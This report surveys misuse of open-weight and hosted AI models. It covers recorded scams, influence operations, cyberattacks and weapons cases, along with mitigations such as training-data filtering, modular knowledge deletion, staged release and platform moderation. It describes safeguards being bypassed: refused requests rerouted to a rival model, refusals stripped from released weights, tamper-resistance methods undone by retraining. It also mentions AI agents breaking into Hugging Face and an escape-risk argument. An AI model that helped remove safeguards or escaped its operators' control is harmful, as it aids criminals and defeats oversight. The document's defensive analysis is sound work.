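Williams and colleagues examined how companies apply this reasoning to their own safeguards. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection, and if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the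 change and stay more protective than the rival.

When a rival offers a laxer model, Williams and colleagues think a company can weaken its own safeguards without changing the overall risk of misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Many would-be attackers may use the best-known chatbot, in which case weakening its safeguards would help them even though a laxer model exists elsewhere. A company may also misjudge its rival's protections because it can't see all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

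Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether one release increases the risk of misuse, but it doesn't show whether the overall risk is already unacceptable. A developer could report the change in risk both since the latest comparable model and since a fixed date. The second figure would be rougher, and no single developer would be responsible for it, but it would show a gradual rise.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

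In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, published a framework for deciding when an open release is too risky. In it, Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what rules people use the model, and what oversight exists.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from criminals to ordinary mistakes.
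- **Enabling capability:** the skills that make a particular harm possible, especially those that attackers would otherwise lack.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can resist the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can handle. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that capacity. A model could therefore be acceptable to release only where companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. But weights cross borders freely, so a developer can't limit a release to places with strong defences.

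Tse and colleagues argue that a lower level of ability should count as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model in any setting, without filters or account controls to reduce some of the risk. Developers should therefore judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, rather than by how the original version behaves.

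This reasoning is sound for misuse, but open models also help defenders, which affects the fourth dimension. Tse and colleagues accept this and say thresholds could rise over time if the community gets better at finding and countering threats. In their view, whether an open release lowers the overall risk depends on whether defenders adapt faster than models improve and attackers get hold of them.

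The framework has no scale for any of the four dimensions and no formula for combining them. It relies on an overall judgement, so two developers could follow it carefully and still disagree about the same model. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, also has a commercial interest in how much risk counts as acceptable.

Part of the framework uses the best closed models as a baseline, which moves as they improve. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass this baseline and lighter measures for those well below it. But if the best closed models improve quickly, an open model well below them may still be more dangerous than anything available two years earlier. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by setting absolute red lines, which should stop a release regardless of what other models can do, and by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative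 trend calls for a different threshold.

They leave out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. The best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is consistent with that view, since it began inside a company that controlled its own models. Williams and colleagues suggest that wider release could increase the risk. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second could roughly double the chance that at least one does. But that argument is about the number of risky systems in use, so it applies to closed models as well as open ones.

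## What misuse has been recorded so far

ChatGPT and its clones have been in use for four years, long enough to check some early forecasts of misuse. When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, many experts expected a flood of scams and disinformation. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted this in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). They noted that open models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been available for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study.

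Narayanan and Kapoor thought reports of malicious use were absent because writing had never been the hard part of spam or propaganda. Propagandists still have to reach an audience, and spammers have to find the few people who will fall for a scam. Some spammers make their messages less convincing on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about chatbots holding a personal conversation with each target. They said people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few more months.

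Many reports have appeared since, mostly from companies that run closed models. OpenAI has published reports since early 2024, and Google and Anthropic also publish them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### Influence operations

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far a message travels. An operation in Category One stays among its own accounts on one platform. The higher categories require evidence that an operation spread to other platforms, the news media or public figures. The table gives the ratings of four operations from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) and one that OpenAI reported in October.

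| Operation | Reported by | What the chatbot was used for | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political campaign | Anthropic | Batches of 50 posts made to look spontaneous | 1 |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Anthropic | Conversations in the name of a real activist | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
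| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | Anthropic | Reports, UN testimony and files on critics | 3 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | OpenAI | Internal reports and public material | 5 |

The Bangladeshi operation is close to what people feared in 2023. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to run a program that produced false stories in fixed batches, for videos aimed at people with limited literacy. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

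The Russian operation got much further by relying on people. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators set up a research organisation and hired local staff, who interviewed regional experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. According to OpenAI, the campaign probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, which made it the first Category Five operation the company had disrupted.

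An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported at the same time placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real media outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Its operators posed as seven invented journalists and used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. Both operations reached readers through institutions people already trusted, or a convincing imitation of one.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that producing lies was not what limited these operations, at least so far. Chatbots have made it easier to run a false front, but operators still need some way to reach people. The ratings don't measure how many people an operation persuaded, and operators' own claims are unreliable. The Russian group, for example, asked ChatGPT to find incidents the group could take credit for, even where it had played no part.

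The Iranian opposition network is closer to the danger that most worried Narayanan and Kapoor. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the network's accounts drew.

### Fraud and spam

The same ability to keep up a conversation has been more useful to fraudsters. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps with Claude's help and then used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people and sending about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users paid to keep talking. The studio also hired real people for video calls, about one for every three AI personas, to reassure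 suspicious users.

Trained refusals did little to prevent this, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with a companion chatbot, and nothing in it showed that the user believed the companion was human. Refusals in an open-weight model would have had the same problem. Anthropic caught the scheme by looking across accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. Anthropic reported how many people the personas talked to, but not how many lost money or how much they lost.

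Other cases involve established criminal businesses that have adopted AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use ChatGPT to make its existing work faster and more accurate. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet, whose members used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and impersonating the police. Such groups already had staff and victims, so it is hard to say how much of the harm would have happened without AI.

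There is less evidence on ordinary spam. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor described how machine-written submissions had overrun a science fiction magazine and a question-and-answer site, but they did not count these as malicious because the senders mostly wanted to save time or earn a little money. Security researchers now have a similar problem. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs that didn't work appeared online, and researchers had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

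### Cybercrime

Cybercrime has changed the most since 2023. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the owners. That November, it described a suspected state-sponsored group whose attacks ran with little human involvement. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules against cyber misuse.

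The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are more serious. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. That may be right, but the company could also have missed some cases.

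Google has evidence beyond one chatbot's logs because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims. In May 2026, Google reported the first attacker it had found with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Such an exploit attacks a flaw that has no fix yet. Google may have stopped this one before the attacker could use it widely.

In September Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Two months later it had found one. Help Net Security reports that investigators found a system on a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. The system compared web applications before and after a fix, identified the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it without human help. The server also held data stolen from victims.

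Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. One month's count can't show that AI caused the increase, and defenders also use AI to find flaws and attacks they might once have missed.

Two of Google's findings involve models outside any chatbot company's control. The exposed server was connected to several leading models and to others that ran locally. A suspected Chinese espionage group appears to have run open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, where no chatbot company could monitor its prompts. These cases confirm that real attackers use such models, as laboratory tests had suggested they could. They do not establish how much of the work the models did or whether the attacks would have failed without them.

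### Biological and conventional weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The cases are hard to interpret because the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company said the cases could not show that anyone would ever use such capabilities to develop biological weapons.

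In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have changed how easily a mosquito-borne virus spreads and evades immunity. The request came through a platform serving dozens of researchers. Its developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer questions that Claude refused, so the block simply sent the request to another service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the developer was back within days.

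In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two models that BioTIER had found to refuse relatively few dangerous biology prompts. Anthropic's filters on its stronger models had limited the researcher to these weaker ones. The company judged that the weaker models gave only limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design.

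Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such research is dual-use, so even a company that can read the messages may not be able to tell what the work is for. None of the five cases led to a known attack, and Anthropic did not present them as evidence that one was imminent.

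The evidence on conventional weapons is more direct. Anthropic reported three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and carried out a live field test. In the weapons-development cases, the users already had the hardware and expertise, so Claude sped up existing programmes rather than enabling novices to build weapons.

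*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in May 2026, argues that many of the uses people fear remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. But chatbots now fit that description fairly well. In July, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published a study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival Nigerian jihadist group. Ingram's *The handler was the app* recounts an episode from the study in which a commander asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump the trenches around military bases. His fighters practised the jump and then took a base. Tests of whether chatbots help with mass-casualty weapons would probably not have covered a question like that.

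### Sexual abuse material

Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and other researchers, report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. As with open-weight chatbots, nobody can recall the weights of these image generators once they are released.

This is also the clearest case in which the fears about open release came true. It was discovered because the images circulate and investigators can examine them, even if no company recorded how they were made. A fraudster who drafts emails with a downloaded chatbot leaves much less evidence, since the text may look like anyone else's.

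### Character.AI and harm to users

A chatbot can also harm the person using it. Character.AI, a hosted rival of ChatGPT that let people talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Neither the lawsuits nor the bankruptcy establishes whether the chatbot caused any of the deaths.

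These users were not attempting misuse, and refusing requests for weapons or malware would not have helped them. Companion chatbots appeal to people mainly because they will always keep talking, which may be part of the danger. As rival services multiply, more companies decide for themselves how their chatbots should treat a distressed teenager.

The bankruptcy created another risk, because users' private conversations were among the company's assets. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of those conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but the sale was subject to court approval. Character.AI said user data would move with the platform, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

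Because Character.AI ran its own service, families could sue the company and regulators could question it. If a child came to similar harm using a companion chatbot that ran on a home computer, the model's developer might never hear of the case.

### Why most known cases involve closed models

Most of the cases above involve ChatGPT or Claude, but that doesn't show that criminals prefer them. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records and publish what they find. CBS News pointed out that Anthropic could disclose the biology cases partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

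Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals misuse closed chatbots 1,000 times and downloaded models 5,000 times. If companies detect and publish 5% of the closed cases, and investigators come across 0.1% of the downloaded ones, the public record will contain 50 closed cases and 5 downloaded ones. If the misuse totals were swapped, it would contain 250 closed cases and 1 downloaded one. Closed models make up most of the record either way, so a count of known cases is very weak evidence of which kind of model people misuse more.

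Even the recorded cases involving closed models are not a representative sample. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, and the number of accounts it bans depends on how hard it looks for misuse. Companies also have an interest in how the record appears. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2023 that the makers of closed models benefit from the belief that open ones are dangerous. A company may also prefer not to disclose its own failures, although Anthropic did admit that Claude had complied with some surveillance requests over many sessions.

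Many operations use several models, and each company sees only the part that uses its own model. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so the surveillance continued after Anthropic banned the consultant and ended Claude's role in the development. A count of Claude cases would miss everything the system does after that.

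Stolen accounts make it even harder to tell who is misusing a chatbot. Attackers used one company's stolen key to Claude for about three weeks, and their activity appeared under the company's name. Mandiant has investigated thefts of this kind that cost the victim more than $100,000 in a day. Thieves also resell the access, so the person typing the prompts may be several steps removed from the thief.

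The test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed for LLaMA has the same weakness. They thought hidden malicious use was unlikely because so many examples of harmless misuse had been found. But teachers and editors notice machine-written essays and stories because people submit them. A competent fraudster tries not to be noticed, and nobody could see what people did with LLaMA on their own computers. A few months without reported malicious use therefore couldn't have shown that the leak was safe, and the few known cases involving open models don't show that it was dangerous.

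### What better evidence would look like

Police are well placed to fill this gap. A seized computer may contain a downloaded model, the prompts its owner typed and the messages sent to victims, which could show what the model contributed. Google's exposed server provided a little evidence of this kind. If police recorded which AI tools they found in every fraud investigation, researchers could track the share of open and closed models from year to year. The figures would still cover only people who got caught, who may be less skilled than those who didn't.

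Honeypots, which are decoy computers, record attempts to break into them whether or not anyone is arrested. Those records can show whether automated attacks are becoming more common or more capable, whichever model directs them. Google notes that today's AI attack systems favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces. As attackers get better at hiding those traces, it will be harder to distinguish an AI agent from a person or an ordinary program in honeypot records.

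Surveys of criminal forums could show which models people recommend, what they pay and what they complain about. Sellers exaggerate, so researchers would need to check their claims against working products or known victims. Interviews such as Juelich's can reveal uses that companies and test designers hadn't thought of, though people who have left an armed group may misremember or have reasons to embellish.

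Özcan and colleagues call for national teams to detect and classify AI incidents using definitions shared across countries. Common definitions would help a great deal, because a banned account, a blocked request and a completed theft can each be counted as one "case". Even good counts alone would not establish how much risk a model adds.

Advance predictions offer another check, since nobody can adjust them to fit events. On 15 October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, including Juelich, 2026), which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

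The predictions concern how an attack would happen, so a few years without one would not refute them. A single attack could test several predictions at once, but only if investigators can establish which model the attackers used, how they got it and how it helped them. If the attackers ran a downloaded model, investigators may need to recover their computers to establish this.

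## What can still reduce misuse of freely available models

Only the user can see what a model does on a private computer. Limits on its misuse therefore have to come from the developer when training the model and deciding how to release it, from the websites that distribute copies, or from the banks, software makers and laboratory suppliers that a criminal still has to get past.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

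A model trained to refuse a question usually still has the answer in its weights. If it never learned the answer, removing the refusal doesn't help an attacker, who would still have to teach the model the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well withholding such knowledge works for biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how much of the riskier biology the text contained.

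Their filter had two stages. First, a language model used 24,453 biology documents to list terms that suggested hazardous content, and they searched all the training text for those terms. More than 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further check. Any document with at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether it was about the hazardous subjects or only mentioned a pathogen in passing. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. For one of the models, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, which was about 8% of the total and included a lot of harmless science.

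To measure the models' knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that didn't show the options side by side. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

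The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly weakened the other protections. Filtering therefore guards against both deliberate attempts to undo a model's protections and accidental losses when a well-meaning firm adapts the model.

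This isn't a high barrier in absolute terms, since the retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material, because the collection they used had cost more than $200,000 to make and covered only stand-ins for truly dangerous knowledge. A novice working alone probably has neither the money nor the experts that a state weapons programme has.

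A filtered model can also use information given to it in a prompt. When the researchers put a relevant passage before the question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. They could reduce this by adding circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of a subject, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. They point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if knowing a subject makes a model better at searching for such passages, as it does with people. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

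Filtering the training data works for knowledge that comes from a small number of documents. It has much less effect on how readily a model helps or on its tone, which the model can learn from almost any text. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic writing were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise it. Filtering therefore can't prevent much of the misuse on record. A romance scam, for example, needs fluent, friendly conversation, which developers can't remove from the training data because any chatbot needs it too.

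According to Casper and colleagues, however, OpenAI's researchers found that the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from whatever a filter misses. OpenAI may also have filtered less thoroughly. Outsiders cannot tell why the filtering was ineffective, because developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how much computing they spent removing it.

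Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than virology. Most people who use a chatbot never need to know how a virus adapts to a new host, so a developer can remove that literature without making the model much less useful. But a model learns to attack software largely from the same material that teaches it to write and repair software. Someone who understands why a program mishandles an oversized input can fix the fault or exploit it. A filter strict enough to prevent exploitation would probably also make the model a poor programmer, and programming is one of the main things people want these models for. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, but filtering seems unlikely to produce a model that programs well and is still bad at attacking software.

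Developers' documents suggest that few have filtered training data extensively. Casper and colleagues read the reports for the ten most-downloaded open model families of 2025 and found that six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 didn't mention it, though those companies may have filtered without saying so.

### Making harmful retraining costlier

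A developer who has already trained a model can try to make its safeguards harder to undo. Some methods work like circuit breaking. Others train the model against repeated simulations of someone retraining it for harm, adjusting the weights so that the simulated attempts make less progress.

The results have been poor so far. Papers that introduce such methods often report that they survive thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same methods, none has lasted beyond several hundred steps of retraining, and many fail within dozens. In the original papers, the inventors usually tested the methods themselves, using attacks similar to the narrow range they had trained the model against. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use them.

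Even a much better method of making safeguards hard to remove would have a limited effect on its own, because one expert who removes them can upload the altered model for everyone else. Making removal more difficult still helps where altered copies are hard to find, so its value depends partly on what the distribution websites allow.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about hazardous biology, hoping the models would resist correction. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subjects, perhaps because the invented texts made the models more familiar with biology in general.

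### Keeping hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering can remove information that vaccine researchers and other legitimate users need. A developer could train one model for the public and another for vetted laboratories, but would have to pay for training again with each additional version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues from AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere tried to get the same result from a single training run.

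One method adds small modules to an ordinary network, one for each sensitive subject. Training text about virology switches on the virology module and always trains it, but trains the network's shared core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). General text trains the core, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology. A hosted service could keep the module for approved customers while the public weights left it out.

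The researchers judged each version by how well it predicted text on a subject, and turned this into a ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training.

A ratio of 1 means the version is as good as an ordinary model trained on everything. In a first test on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and separately trained filtered models scored 0.96. On one deleted topic, they scored 0.61 and 0.65 respectively. A model that has never read a story about deadlines can still predict much of one, because most of the words are ordinary English, so these scores don't mean that the models remembered over 60% of the topic.

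The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The modular model again performed nearly as well as filtering, and took about a fifth as much training as five separate models. When the researchers hid the labels on half the training text, it did clearly better than filtering, with a ratio on the deleted subjects of 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology text into the core, whereas the virology module seems to absorb much of it because it has already specialised in similar text. This could matter a good deal in practice, since nobody can label the whole web correctly.

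The method has been tested only on models much smaller than the ones people worry about. The largest had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Deletion worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Their test of resistance to retraining used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect that an attacker with more resources would recover part of what they deleted.

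The cybersecurity result is also weaker than it looks. That module learned from research papers about security, while ordinary computer code was part of the core's training data. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but the experiment didn't test whether it also made the model worse at breaking into a computer.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge from an existing model into new parts that the developer removes before release, so the developer would not have to train a new one from scratch. *Pristine Models* (2026) tried a similar modular strategy on image generators and found that unsafe knowledge separated less well unless the designers directly controlled how the model divided up what it learned.

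### Hosting a model before publishing its weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can still postpone it after training is finished. Casper and colleagues propose a form of staged release in which the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, then publishes the weights only after seeing what users do with it. The developer could even let customers retrain the hosted model without blocking harmful training data, to learn what people are likely to do with the weights. If the developer finds something alarming, it can strengthen the model, delay the release or cancel it.

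Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. According to Tse and colleagues, security partners tested the model first, and Z.ai then widened hosted access before releasing the weights. The delay gave defenders a head start, but it was less suited to discovering misuse, because it was short and anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to wait for the weights. A longer hosted period would reveal more misuse, but a competitor might publish an equally capable model in the meantime, as outsiders did while OpenAI was holding back GPT-2.

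Some technical methods offer a middle ground between fully open and fully closed access, but none is ready for large models. A developer can keep some layers of the network on its own servers and let users run the rest, but then generating each word requires an exchange with those servers, and attackers can often reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Encryption could let people hold a model that runs only with the developer's help. According to Casper and colleagues, existing encryption systems are practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, while the leading open models have trillions.

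### What distribution platforms can remove

Most people get open-weight models and their altered versions from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face. NVIDIA says Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Because so many people use it, the site could make dangerous versions much harder to find.

In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, written for the newsletter Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. These made up roughly 0.2% of the site's models, but their number has grown quickly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports about 600 models with one common label in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. Neither source's figures include altered models that their makers describe as something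 else.

Hugging Face can remove these models and suspend accounts. Its rules, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibit content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or that attempts to generate malicious code. But a model that refuses nothing is not necessarily designed for crime. One developer of software for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the result is just an "answering machine", and some people who download such models want to write violent fiction or study how refusals work. GitHub, the main site for sharing computer code, similarly bans direct support for unlawful attacks that are causing harm, but exempts material that also has a legitimate use.

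The line has proved hard to apply. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same account still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed and an unrestricted Kimi K3.1, and other accounts offered models openly promoted for attacks. The company didn't explain why it had removed one and left the others. Uploaders can also easily satisfy a rule based on what a model is advertised for by changing the advertisement.

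Testing models would be more reliable than reading their labels. A platform could ask each popular model a fixed set of plainly criminal questions and restrict the ones that answer. Casper and colleagues point out that this would be expensive across millions of models of many designs, but a platform could start with the few thousand that people download most or that can do the most damage. It could also require an account and some proof of identity for those models, so that security researchers would still have access.

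Image generators show that a platform may do little to prevent misuse even where it has full control. Hugging Face lets people run models as apps on its own cloud, where it could check every output. The European non-profit AI Forensics audited these apps in mid-2026, and Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that only 3% had any moderation of their output. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing apps removed a woman's clothes from a test picture, although Hugging Face's policy forbids nonconsensual sexual images.

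Removing material from one site also pushes it to others. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its rules in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found thousands of them on Hugging Face. Even if the 5,000 in the headline all came from Civitai's deletions, at most a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared there. The deletions may therefore still have put most of the models out of easy reach, although some will have gone to places that no reporter checked.

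Nvidia, whose chips run many of these models, agreed on 3 September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to Fortune's *It's official* (2026). Nvidia says the site will remain open to the whole industry. Nvidia could pay for far more testing and moderation than Hugging Face has done by itself. But it earns more when more people run models, so it may be slow to remove popular ones.

### Tracing altered models

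When a developer or tester finds a serious fault in an open model, tracing the model's thousands of derivatives could show which ones have inherited it. Tracing could also help platforms find files descended from models they have banned, and help investigators work out which model an attacker used.

Developers can hide a mark in a model's weights before release so that its copies can be traced. Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, compressing the model or merging it with another can make current marks undetectable, even when nobody is trying to remove them. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. This needs no preparation by the developer and takes little computation for a single pair, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a site like Hugging Face would take millions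 of comparisons. Such comparisons also work less well for models with several parents and for copies made by distillation, which share no weights with the original.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a method that takes fewer resources because it relies on the descriptions people post with their models. The study linked models and datasets on Hugging Face into a network, marked a small number whose safeguards were known to be missing, and trained software to identify others that were probably similar. For instance, a model trained on a dataset from which someone had deleted all the refusals is suspect, even if its name doesn't suggest that its safeguards are missing. The method depends on makers describing their work honestly. Many do because they want others to use it, but a criminal group has no reason to.

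These methods find only models that somebody has shared, so tracing helps contain the spread of altered models but does very little about private use.

### Strengthening the targets

The remaining measures make crimes harder to carry out, whichever model the criminal uses. Even with a perfect answer from a chatbot, a criminal still has to break into a computer, obtain materials or persuade a bank to move money, and defenders can obstruct each of these steps.

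Software makers and their customers can install fixes faster. Suppose attackers need 10 days to turn a published fix into a working attack and customers take 30 days to install it, leaving them exposed for 20 days. If a new model cuts the attackers' work to 1 day, the exposure rises to 29 days. If customers then start installing fixes within 3 days, it falls to 2. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Updating a browser protects it from attacks on flaws its maker has already fixed. Fast updating doesn't help against flaws the maker hasn't found, and a hospital can't restart its equipment every time a fix comes out.

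For biological weapons, Tse and colleagues suggest compulsory checks by companies that make DNA to order. These companies can compare each order with known pathogen sequences and ask the customer to explain a match. The check works whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot or a textbook. It has to cover nearly all suppliers, though, because a customer turned away by one can try the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a reason to focus on prevention. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well.

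Banks can hold a large first payment to an unfamiliar account, or call the customer before sending it. Even if the fraudster's message is convincing, the delay gives the victim time to talk to a relative. But these checks also delay honest customers, and some schemes wouldn't trigger them. For example, users of the AI-run dating apps that Anthropic uncovered paid to keep chatting, and those payments probably looked to a bank like any other app purchase.

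### Which measures need the user's cooperation

The table starts with the measures that depend least on the user. The last column covers the case where one major developer in another country keeps publishing capable models and takes no part in these measures.

| Measure | Does it need the user's cooperation? | If one major developer abroad declines |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening targets | No | Still works |
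| Filtering training data | No, but a skilled user can restore some knowledge | Fails for that developer's models |
| Deleting modules before release | No, with the same exception; unproven in large models | Fails for that developer's models |
| Removal by platforms | No, but users can go to another site | Works on participating sites |
| Hosted access before release | No, but a patient user can wait | Fails for that developer's models |
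| Tracing derivatives | Partly, since users can keep copies private or disguise them | Works by comparing weights, not by hidden marks |
| Tamper-resistant training | Largely, since current methods yield to modest effort | Fails for that developer's models |
| Optional filters and licence terms | Yes | Fails for that developer's models |

Hosting platforms can still limit misuse of freely available models better than most developers' measures can. An American site can remove a dangerous derivative of a Chinese model without asking the Chinese developer. It can't make ModelScope, a large Chinese site, remove it too, but many users would have to look harder to find it.

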